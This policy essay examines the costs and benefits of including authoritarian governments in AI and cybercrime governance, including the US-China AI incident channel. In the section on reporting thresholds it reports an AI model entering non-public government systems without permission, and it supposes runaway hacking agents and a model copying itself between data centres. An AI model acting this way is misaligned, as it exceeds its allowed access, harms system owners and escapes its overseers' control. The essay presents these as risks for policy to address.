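Other lawyers doubted that the categories were so distinct. *Limits of Authoritarian International Law* (Mallat, 2020) argued that the three offences have too much in common with traditional or liberal law to define an authoritarian kind. *Legal Games* (Hurd, 2020) observed that democratic and authoritarian governments both use law to pursue their goals. Democracies wrote some very broad terrorism laws after 2001. These replies weaken the case for judging a rule by who proposed it, but it is still useful to ask whether the rule makes it easier to punish peaceful opponents.

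### Russia and the UN Cybercrime Convention

Ginsburg's article cited Russia's plan for a UN treaty on cybercrime as an early sign of the trend. The Council of Europe had already drawn up an international treaty on the subject, the Budapest Convention of 2001, which now has 82 members, including the United States, Brazil and Nigeria. Russia is the only current or former member of the Council that never signed it. *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'*, an article in the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, traces Russia's alternative to a 2016 forum in St Petersburg held under the auspices of the FSB, the Russian security service.

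In December 2019 the UN General Assembly voted to start drafting a cybercrime treaty, by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions. Most Western democracies voted against it but took part in the talks. Russia wanted the treaty to cover "extremism", "subversion" and "discrediting the authorities". The final text instead lists offences such as hacking, online fraud and child sexual abuse material.

The authoritarian side also lost a vote on human rights. In August 2024 Iran asked negotiators to delete a clause stating that "nothing in this Convention shall be interpreted as permitting suppression of human rights". Russia and India were among 23 governments that voted for the deletion, and 102 voted against it. The General Assembly adopted the convention without a vote on 24 December 2024.

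Rights groups still objected, mainly because the duty to share electronic evidence extends far beyond the listed crimes to any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. If a country punishes insults to its president with five years in prison, its police can ask another member for a critic's messages. The other government may refuse if it believes the request is meant to punish someone for political opinions, but a government that jails its own critics has little reason to refuse.

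The main human rights clause has a similar gap. It requires governments to respect only "their obligations" under human rights law, and China has never ratified the UN covenant on civil and political rights.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, warned before the last negotiating session that the draft risked criminalising protected speech and granting broad surveillance powers. *The UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2025), from the hawkish Washington think tank FDD, called the resulting treaty a "Trojan horse" that Russia could use to press the United States into helping with repression. Some democratic governments were worried too. CEPA, another Washington think tank, reported in *UN Threatens Internet Freedom, Privacy, and Due Process* that the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of more than 40 governments including the United States, had said that others could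 misuse the treaty for repression at home and abroad. CEPA also asked why law enforcement officials from the same governments were less concerned.

Supporters in democracies defended the UN Cybercrime Convention. When the European Commission proposed in 2025 that the European Union sign it, the Commission argued that the safeguards were strong and that police would gain partners outside the Budapest Convention. The Cipher Brief's *The UN Cybercrime Convention Is Digital Solidarity's First Real Test* argued that a collapse would also have suited Moscow, which could then have claimed that international law did not regulate cybercrime. CircleID's *A Collision Between Tech Policy and Foreign Policy* added that Western complaints gave America's rivals evidence of selfish motives that they could show developing countries.

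The surveillance powers are also less distinctively Russian than critics sometimes imply. The Budapest Convention already requires its members to be able to intercept internet traffic in real time, and neither it nor the UN convention requires them to record everyone's traffic. Techdirt's *UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2024) is hostile to the UN convention but credits democratic negotiators with removing the worst proposed crimes and creating a basis for guardrails.

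Most of the large democracies have now signed the UN Cybercrime Convention. Seventy-two governments signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. Estonia, which blamed Russia for a wave of cyberattacks in 2007, became the 78th signatory in June 2026, according to the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ (*Эстония подписала Конвенцию ООН против киберпреступности*, 2026). By December there were 96 signatories, including Britain, Canada, Australia and two-thirds of the EU's members, but not the United States (Propp, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, 2026). The treaty needs 40 ratifications to take effect, and only three countries have ratified it. Russia has not. Meduza reported in August that Moscow planned to ratify with reservations because it disagreed with parts of the treaty it had initiated.

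The convention therefore supports only part of Ginsburg's theory. Russia got a new global institution and a broad duty to cooperate, but not the political crimes it wanted. It may get another chance in January 2027, when governments meet in Vienna to discuss a supplementary protocol that could add offences. Governments also have to decide who may observe how they apply the convention. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) report in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that governments failed in January 2026 to agree on rules for campaigners and other outside groups. Proposals under discussion would restrict references to the situation in particular countries, so an observer might be unable to describe how a member had used the treaty against journalists.

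### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China led the drafting of a different kind of agreement for AI. It proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025 but did not win formal approval for it that year. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation has its headquarters. The founders included Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Venezuela, Serbia and Brazil, as well as 12 Asian and ten African countries (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*). At least seven more countries signed on 31 July, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, according to Fudan University (2026).

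Most of the named founders are authoritarian, but Brazil clearly is not. No Western country has joined. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing and told the conference the next day that "every nation needs a seat at the table", as Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported. His presence gave the organisation respectability that its membership alone might not have given it.

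A council of members makes WAICO's decisions, and a secretariat carries them out. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a project that monitors Chinese standards for European standards bodies, says that any state may join and that the council can admit observers. The agreement commits the organisation to the UN Charter and to respect for "national sovereignty and civilizational diversity". According to Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law, the first of its stated purposes is human-centric AI that is available to all.

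China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes the aim of the World AI Cooperation Organisation as "beneficial, safe and fair" AI for all humanity and does not mention human rights. Chinese diplomats do use the term, but they emphasise development. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a Chinese institute's analysis, which cites Beijing's position at the UN that development is a fundamental human right in the digital era. It is reasonable to raise poor countries' claims to computing power, but a government can satisfy a right to development while jailing its critics, so the wording favours China.

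Nothing in these descriptions shows that WAICO will help governments pursue dissidents, as the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation has done. Participants in the Brookings discussion thought WAICO was more about appearances than clear commitments. It does not yet fit Ginsburg's definition of authoritarian law, but a council without Western members could adopt standards for surveillance or content controls with little opposition.

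### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution that governments adopted without a vote, set up a scientific panel of 40 independent experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to every government. Both exclude military AI, so they do not cover accidents between hostile armed forces, which are the most direct reason to include rivals.

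Several rules limit any government's influence over the panel. Members serve in a personal capacity and disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two can have the same nationality. Their reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel's first report, presented in July 2026, included human rights, information and democracy among its seven subjects. China votes in the General Assembly, which appoints the panel, but this evidently did not keep those subjects out. The panel, however, made no policy recommendations on any of them.

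The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from more than 160 countries. The resolution lists human rights as one of its seven topics and does not contain the word "sovereignty".

| Text | Human rights | Sovereignty | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Cybercrime Convention | Members must respect their existing obligations | A separate article protects it | Binding after 40 ratifications |
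| WAICO agreement | Absent from China's official summary | Respect for it is a principle | A treaty, with no known limits on AI |
| UN resolution on the panel and Dialogue | One of seven topics | Not mentioned | None for AI policy |

Human rights were much less prominent in what governments said at the meeting. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, which represents most developing countries. Türkiye and Japan did not mention them either, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay did. The split does not match the divide between democracies and autocracies, since Japan is a democracy and the Group of 77 includes many. Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77 but raised human rights in its own statement, so a bloc's joint statement can leave out what some of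 its members want.

The two co-chairs, from Estonia and El Salvador, nevertheless listed the protection of human rights as a recurring theme in their summary, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. This was possible partly because governments did not negotiate the summary. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out that this also gives it less political weight. Governments will have a harder task before the Dialogue's second meeting, in New York in May 2027, when they are due to negotiate "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance.

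### Does staying away make the wording worse?

Defenders of engagement argue that governments that refuse to negotiate with authoritarian ones leave them to write the rules. The cybercrime talks are good evidence for this. When governments could not reach consensus, substantive decisions needed a two-thirds majority, and the human rights clause survived because its supporters were there to vote. If the democracies had walked out in 2021, Russia would have had a much better chance of keeping "extremism" in the text.

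A government can also endorse a text after fixing only some of its wording. *How Authoritarians Use International Law*, a shorter version of Ginsburg's argument, argues that democracies still have opportunities to push back together. This is easiest when they write the first draft. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on AI that urged governments to stop using systems they could not operate in line with human rights law. China co-sponsored it. The resolution is not binding, so China gave up little, but its support did not weaken the wording as critics might have expected.

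The case for joining is weaker for WAICO because its founders have already agreed on its text. A democracy that joined now could influence later decisions, but it would also strengthen an institution built around China's priorities. Observers could follow its work without endorsing those priorities. Inviting China to Western-led talks did not stop it from building its own forum. It proposed WAICO less than two years after signing the Bletchley Declaration.

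Democracies also disagree with each other about what belongs in a safety text. China had no delegation at the negotiations on the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights and democracy, but the United States pressed for looser obligations on private companies. The final text lets each member choose how to apply its principles to companies, and it largely exempts national security. A study by the think tank GPPi describes the convention as a mixture of ambition and compromise.

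In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. That July the Trump administration called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from an American guide to managing AI risk. It also ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met its standard of ideological neutrality. The order covers government purchases rather than everything the public may read. American companies can challenge it in court, whereas Chinese companies have no comparable way to contest the meaning of "core socialist values".

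## What AI talks with authoritarian governments have produced

Governments that disagree about what makes AI safe have agreed to several statements about it. Since the Bletchley summit, China has signed some of these statements, declined others, and held talks with the United States under two presidents. These contacts have produced new channels of communication and many promises, but there is almost no public evidence that they have changed how any authoritarian government builds, tests or uses AI.

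### Signatures at Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

At the second AI summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work towards shared risk thresholds. A threshold is the point at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need special safeguards, for example because it could help someone make a chemical weapon. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates signed, but China, which attended the ministers' meeting, did not. The signatories wanted proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris, but governments agreed on no thresholds there, so the Gulf governments never had to apply any.

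Sixteen companies made a promise in Seoul that outsiders could check. Each would publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, setting out which levels of risk it would not accept and how it would stay below them. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks within those limits. The sixteen included Zhipu AI, from China, and two Emirati organisations, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. G42 published its framework in February 2025, with thresholds for biological threats and hacking. Zhipu had not published one by the end of that year, and some Western companies also missed the deadline.

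G42's framework is the clearest change in conduct to follow any of the summits, because G42 publicly promised it by a set date and met the deadline. But G42 had good commercial reasons to look careful even without a summit. It needed American chips, and Microsoft had invested $1.5 billion in the company a month before the Seoul summit, after American officials pressed G42 to cut its ties with Chinese suppliers.

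In Paris in February 2025, about 60 governments and organisations, including China and India, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, criticised heavy regulation and warned that working with authoritarian regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". The statement contained no verifiable requirements, so China committed to almost nothing by signing it.

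China, the United States and Britain came together again in February 2026, when they were among the 86 countries and two international organisations that endorsed the New Delhi declaration. It listed voluntary initiatives and set no limits. A day earlier, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

The number of countries signing rose from 28 at Bletchley to 86 in New Delhi, while the texts focused less on catastrophic risk, as one would expect from Downs and colleagues' argument about shallow treaties.

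### The Geneva talks and the Lima statement

Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments would talk about AI. Officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology industry. The delegations issued no joint statement and made no commitments that could be checked. They held no second round in the remaining eight months of Biden's presidency.

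The two leaders made more progress in Lima that November, when they affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the statement in their own accounts of the meeting, so neither can easily deny agreeing to it. But outsiders cannot verify the commitment, and neither government has announced any change to its forces as a result. The United States, Britain and France had already made the same commitment in 2022, and China had given no public sign that it planned to let a machine launch its missiles.

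The statement's value depends partly on how likely such a disaster was. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI will not start a nuclear war any time soon, in which case the statement removed a very small risk. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* disagrees and reconsiders Cold War crises as if AI had been making the decisions. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer correctly judged it a false alarm. An AI system trained on the military thinking of the time might have recommended a launch.

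The 1983 case also shows a gap in the Lima statement, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. If an AI warning system falsely detected incoming missiles, a commander could order a launch in response without either government breaking its commitment.

### The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026

After Trump took office in January 2025, official talks on AI did not resume until 2026. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May, and specialists in DigiChina's forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* considered the "uncertain promise" of the new channels announced during the visit. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu compared the two governments' accounts of the visit and called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity", because Washington advertised business deals, Beijing advertised a doctrine, and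 they meant different things by stability.

The first US-China AI session of Trump's presidency took place in the United States in September, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry described it as part of the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This ties AI to tariffs, so if the two countries' trade truce collapses, the officials who discuss AI may stop meeting too. The truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

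During the state visit, the US and Chinese presidents agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Their militaries were also to sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The article described the Chinese statement as one page with little detail.

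The White House announced the agreement in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council confirmed it the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. They match closely on the dialogue and the channel, but the two governments' accounts later diverged as American officials said more.

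| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Next session | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Planned work | Testing before release and human judgment, according to Bessent | Views on risks and benefits |
| Military decisions | Humans must be involved, according to Bessent | No such pledge |

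The Trump administration calls AI of every kind "super intelligence". The White House said the US and Chinese governments had agreed to use the term, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese text kept "AI", as did Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The name is unimportant, but the mismatch is a reason for caution when only one government reports an agreement.

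Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, gave the fullest description of the planned work in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the Americans expected "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to discuss keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He was describing American expectations rather than a joint agreement, and China's public summary included neither subject. Bessent did not say that either government would make its companies test anything. According to the same article, Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

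### Who would answer, and about what

The United States and China have not said publicly who will staff the incident channel, what counts as a reportable incident, or what a government should do after receiving an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent said only that either side should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models.

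An incident that OpenAI disclosed shows how hard it could be to set a threshold for reporting. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, one of the company's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service without permission. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached records on individual patients. An official could reasonably report this or ignore it, since the model had crossed a border into a government system but did no known damage, and the victim was neither American nor Chinese. If officials reported every such case, the other side might stop paying attention, but if they reported only disasters, alerts might come too late.

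Alerts can also make matters worse. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. An American company's runaway hacking agent inside a Chinese power company would look much like an American cyberattack. A quick message from Washington could help, but Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe it.

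Each government can easily test the channel by sending a message, as the Americans and Soviets could with their 1963 hotline, but it cannot easily check whether the other is using it honestly. If a Chinese company lost control of a model and Beijing kept quiet, the Americans would receive no message, just as if nothing had happened. The channel therefore works without enforcement for warnings that a government wants to send, such as news that criminals have stolen a model. It offers little assurance about accidents that would embarrass the government or reveal a secret project. Officials also cannot report what companies hide from them, so the channel's usefulness depends on each country's rules for its own developers.

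The dialogue's November session tests whether the two governments do what they announce. They had not published a date by 17 November, the day before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen began, and they do not seem to have announced by early December that the session took place. Officials may have met quietly. American and Chinese officials did so earlier in the year, when they discussed an American allegation that China had resumed nuclear testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). If they did not meet in November, the dialogue missed its first deadline within ten weeks.

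### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). Bessent called this one of the main achievements of the trip.

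The Chinese accounts contain no such agreement. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. This is one leader's proposal, and it does not mention armed forces. In Xinhua's longer report in Chinese, Trump proposes cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". That report also records an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but nothing on military AI.

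Three explanations are possible. The leaders may have agreed in conversation and China may have chosen not to publish the agreement, perhaps because its armed forces had not approved the wording. Xi may have made the general remark about human control, which Bessent then described as a military commitment. Or China may have thought the point too obvious to report. The last explanation is less likely because China published a narrower sentence of the same kind in the 2024 Lima statement. A promise that only Washington has announced is weaker than the Lima statement, because Beijing can later deny making it.

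The wording is also vague. "Any military decisions" would cover a drone that picks its own target, while "major military actions" might cover only the start of a campaign. A person who approves a list of a hundred targets in a few minutes could count as "involved" while having little control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. It probably adds little, because a 2023 Pentagon directive already required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and Beijing's Global AI Governance Initiative called for human control of AI that same year.

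Xi and Trump also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, and the three presidents promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", which all five recognised nuclear powers had affirmed in January 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Arms Control Association noted that their statement contained no steps to limit arsenals or manage the risks. The points it listed did not include AI either, although the meeting was an obvious occasion to bring Russia into the Lima commitment on human control.

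### Chip controls and Trump's rejection of global rules

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American commerce department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including through data centres outside China where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent said Nvidia's H200, the company's second-tier AI chip, was still the best China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while they tried to build their own.

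The controls limit what Chinese developers can train whether or not Beijing agrees, so they are easier to credit with an effect than any of the statements. However, they cannot make a Chinese company test its models, and they give Beijing a reason to suspect that American talk of safety is meant to keep China behind. The talks continued this time. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi greeted Trump at the airport, something he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012.

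In Shenzhen, Xi, the authoritarian leader, asked for more cooperation on AI safety. Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but accepted that its harmful elements needed careful management. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Xi had called for shared rules and technical standards in Shanghai in July.

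China has little to lose from its enthusiasm, because rules that slowed the leading developers would mostly slow American companies, and China could help shape those rules through its new organisation in Shanghai. It would be easier to judge whether Beijing is sincere if Washington accepted an offer and asked for inspections. Washington has refused, so nobody has tested Beijing's sincerity, and opponents of inclusion cannot fairly blame Beijing for the lack of an agreement that Washington did not want.

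### Who signed at the military AI summits

Chinese and American support has also shifted at the conferences on military AI. Both countries endorsed a modest call to action at the first, in The Hague in February 2023. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a "blueprint" that called for human control over decisions on nuclear weapons. The United States endorsed it and China did not, although Xi accepted similar wording from Biden two months later. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, and neither China nor the United States did.

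| Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, military AI, February 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | No | Yes |
| Seoul, military AI, September 2024 | No | Yes |
| Paris, February 2025 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, military AI, February 2026 | No | No |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Yes | Yes |

Of these seven texts, China endorsed four and the United States five. The military texts were voluntary, and no one had the right to inspect a signatory's weapons. It is hard to find a weapon that either country changed or abandoned because of them. China's refusals are a little more informative than its signatures. A government that expected to ignore every text would have no reason to turn any down, so Beijing apparently thinks some wording could constrain or embarrass it.

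### The case for doubting the talks

Sceptics can point to China's record with other crisis lines. Washington and Moscow used their hotline dozens of times during the Cold War, according to the defence website War on the Rocks. Washington and Beijing announced a secure telephone link between their presidents in April 1998. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that calls on it went unanswered after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. China also left a separate line between the defence ministries unused when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, and during the dispute over a Chinese balloon above the United States in 2023.

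China has stopped other talks to punish the United States. The two governments last discussed nuclear arms control formally in November 2023, and China did not follow up, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. If China can suspend an AI dialogue whenever tensions over Taiwan rise, the dialogue would be least available when the risk of the two militaries misreading each other is highest.

On this view, Beijing has already been rewarded. Asia Times reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators were saying that Washington had asked for the planned talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand in AI. Xi then made a state visit to Washington and hosted two other presidents in Shenzhen. In return, China promised to exchange views and open a communication line, though it may not answer when the line is used. If Bessent's account is right, it also promised to follow a principle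 it already claimed to hold.

The additional-effect test supports much of the sceptics' case. The Lima and Shenzhen commitments closely resemble existing policy, and the summit declarations required almost nothing. But the test gives the sceptics less support on the incident channel, because there is no sign that Beijing and Washington would have set one up without the talks. The evidence about unanswered calls also comes from military and diplomatic crises, in which silence was a way of showing anger. Beijing would have less reason to stay silent if a stolen Chinese model were attacking banks in both countries.

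### The case for continuing them

Supporters expect more from repeated meetings than from any single one. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain talks on shared risks if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow, and both sides see practical value in them. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the two countries' officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* adds that unofficial talks among experts are useful but cannot replace contact between governments, even if that contact is modest at first. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested that the two sides might begin with nonsensitive technical information.

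Existing lines would also work badly in an AI emergency. According to Logogram, the link between the defence ministries needs 48 hours' notice to arrange a call, and the people who answer it lack the expertise to judge what an AI incident means. A model that is copying itself between data centres could spread widely in that time. If the two governments appointed technical staff to both ends of a channel, those staff could judge such an incident, which nobody on the current lines can do.

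The maritime agreement is weaker evidence than its admirers suggest. China cancelled the agreement's meetings after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and resumed them only in April 2024. In October 2023 the Pentagon counted more than 180 dangerous Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. The agreement's survival shows only that both governments found the meetings worth holding. Any further effect would be in the interceptions it prevented, which cannot be counted.

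Changes in how Chinese companies test their models would be easier to observe. A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review cites a finding by Concordia, a Beijing-based AI safety consultancy, that five of China's ten leading model developers had reported safety evaluation results with any release over the past year. That count predates the September agreement, so it can serve as a baseline. If the number rose to eight or nine in 2027, the dialogue might have contributed, though new Chinese regulations or foreign customers' demands could also explain the increase. The evidence for the dialogue's influence would be much stronger if Chinese officials first raised a testing method there and Chinese regulators then required it.

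## Terms of participation that limit the legitimacy cost

Democracies that include an authoritarian government in talks can still limit what the talks cover and who attends, and decide who runs them and how members leave. Most of these terms reduce the prestige a ruler gains, but they may also reduce what the ruler will offer in return.

### Scope, rank and wording

Talks on a narrow technical subject give a government little room to promote its political ideas or pass off censorship as safety. China Books Review's *Before parity* argues that Washington and Beijing can take practical steps without the conditions for comprehensive governance. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests starting with a shared way to define urgent safety concerns. The Incidents at Sea Agreement is a good precedent because the US and Soviet navies kept using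 it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. But narrow agreements can be shallow, and they rarely include promises that dissidents can quote, as the Helsinki Final Act did.

Sending officials instead of leaders removes most of what a ruler's opponents could learn from a meeting, though the evidence for this is indirect. Officials also often cannot settle what their leaders have not decided. The American and Chinese officials who met in Geneva in May 2024 made no commitments, whereas their presidents agreed in Lima six months later to keep nuclear weapons under human control.

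Closed sessions for allies, like the Bletchley meeting on testing, let friendly governments share secrets and doubts they would not discuss in front of a rival. They also show that inviting a government does not mean endorsing it. China signed the Bletchley Declaration despite being left out of the testing meeting, so a government will sometimes accept a lesser role. The risk is that it will then build a forum where it has a greater role. China proposed its own AI organisation within two years, but the closed session was probably not the cause, because Xi had launched his Global AI Governance Initiative before the summit.

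Governments can also leave statements of shared values out of the final text. The 1963 hotline memorandum dealt with cables and terminals, which gave Moscow nothing to quote as American approval of its system. Leaving out condemnation may help as well. In a 2026 letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a freelance policy adviser doubted that China would negotiate after an American executive had called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". The letter cites a study in which negative portrayals of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats. The study did not cover leaders, and American and Chinese officials held their AI session that same month anyway. Silence about values is reasonable in an agreement on viruses but would be evasive in one on police use of AI.

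### When a ruler pays for recognition

Removing the ceremony may mean losing the concession too. In *Quid Pro Quo Diplomacy*, Malis and Smith model a ruler who offers a foreign leader a concession in exchange for a visit. The foreign leader weighs private evidence and costs, as the president did in their earlier study. A larger concession makes it worthwhile to visit a weaker ruler. Potential challengers know this, so they learn less about the ruler's strength from a visit that required a large concession. If the concession is large enough, the foreign leader would come whatever the evidence, and challengers learn nothing from the visit.

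Suppose first that challengers can watch the whole negotiation. In the model, a challenger acts if the cost of trying is lower than the chance of success, and the cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If challengers think an attempt has a 50% chance of success, there is a 50% chance that one happens, so the ruler's risk of falling is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. Now suppose, with invented numbers, that a visit has a 50% chance of happening, and that it would lower the challengers' estimate to 40% while its absence would raise it to 60%. The ruler's risk would be 16% with a visit and 36% without one, which averages 26%. Seeking a visit therefore makes the ruler slightly less safe, even before counting the concession made to get it. Malis and Smith prove that this holds generally in their model, so no ruler makes a concession for a visit when challengers can watch the whole negotiation.

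When talks are secret, rulers cannot show that they offered nothing. If challengers expect the foreign government to want something, they treat the lack of a visit as a sign of weakness, so the ruler has to make concessions to get one. Malis and Smith call this a "diplomatic resource curse", because having something to offer can leave a ruler worse off than isolation would. Both leaders gain only if a deal seemed unlikely beforehand. The ruler also does better if the size of the concession becomes public afterwards, because rulers are tempted to offer too much in secret and challengers expect this.

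This matters most for rulers with serious opponents at home. Xi has no open challenger, so he would be making concessions mainly to gain international standing, which the model leaves out. The model also omits the visiting leader's own political needs, and a president who wants the photograph as much as the ruler does is in a poor position to demand concessions for it.

Azerbaijan shows both the appeal and the weakness of such a trade. President Ilham Aliyev wanted a private meeting with Obama at the 2016 nuclear security summit in Washington, and American officials asked him to free political prisoners. He released two and got a meeting with the vice president instead. A month later his government jailed two other activists.

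Publicly recognizing a ruler is worthwhile when the ruler first delivers something new and hard to reverse. Aliyev could easily reverse his concession, but a government cannot take back its companies' test results once it has published them. *Quid Pro Quo Diplomacy* implies that a ruler must concede more when the concession is a policy that takes years to carry out, because the next ruler may abandon it.

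Game theorists use "cheap talk" for a message that the sender loses nothing by sending, so listeners have little reason to believe it. Patell and Guest contrast it with costly signals, such as mobilising troops in a crisis, and with "tying hands", or making a promise that would be damaging to break. An unverified pledge from a ruler who controls the press is close to cheap talk. A democracy that stages a ceremony for such a pledge gives up something of value for almost nothing in return.

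The invented numbers used earlier to compare agreements show when a leaders' signing ceremony is justified. In that example, a ceremony adds 0.5 percentage points of risk and quiet talks add 0.05. A quiet, unverified pledge has a 0.4 chance of compliance and removes 0.6 points of risk, a net reduction of 0.55 points. If the ceremony persuades the ruler to admit inspectors and the chance of compliance rises to 0.8, the pledge removes 1.2 points, a net reduction of 0.7 points. The ceremony is justified only if it raises the chance of compliance above 0.7. Otherwise the democracy should keep the talks quiet.

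### Observers, critics and hosts

An observer may attend and usually speak, but not vote. The Arctic Council admitted China as an observer in 2013, on condition that observers recognise the Arctic states' sovereignty in the region. China remains an observer, but in 2018 it called itself a "near-Arctic state". The more basic drawback for AI is that an observer learns what others know and promises little in return, whereas the main reason to include China is to get commitments from it. Observer status makes more sense as a trial period before membership.

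Access for civil society lets people outside a government's delegation contradict it. Under the Aarhus Convention, a mainly European treaty on environmental rights, members of the public can complain to a committee about a government's conduct. After Belarus closed the environmental group Ecohome in 2021, the other members voted to suspend some of Belarus's privileges under the treaty, and Belarus withdrew the next year. The process worked as intended, but losing China in the same way would do more damage to an AI agreement than losing Belarus did to an environmental treaty. Critics who live under the government in question put themselves at risk by testifying, so organisers could accept evidence from exiles and foreign researchers on their behalf.

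Organisers can write conditions into the agreement with a host. The UN's host agreements normally protect participants from prosecution for what they say at a conference, but they do little to protect local critics outside the hall, who were the ones Egypt and Azerbaijan arrested. Argentina's junta made most of its arrests before and after the World Cup, so useful conditions would need to apply from months before an event until months after it, with a monitor in the country throughout.

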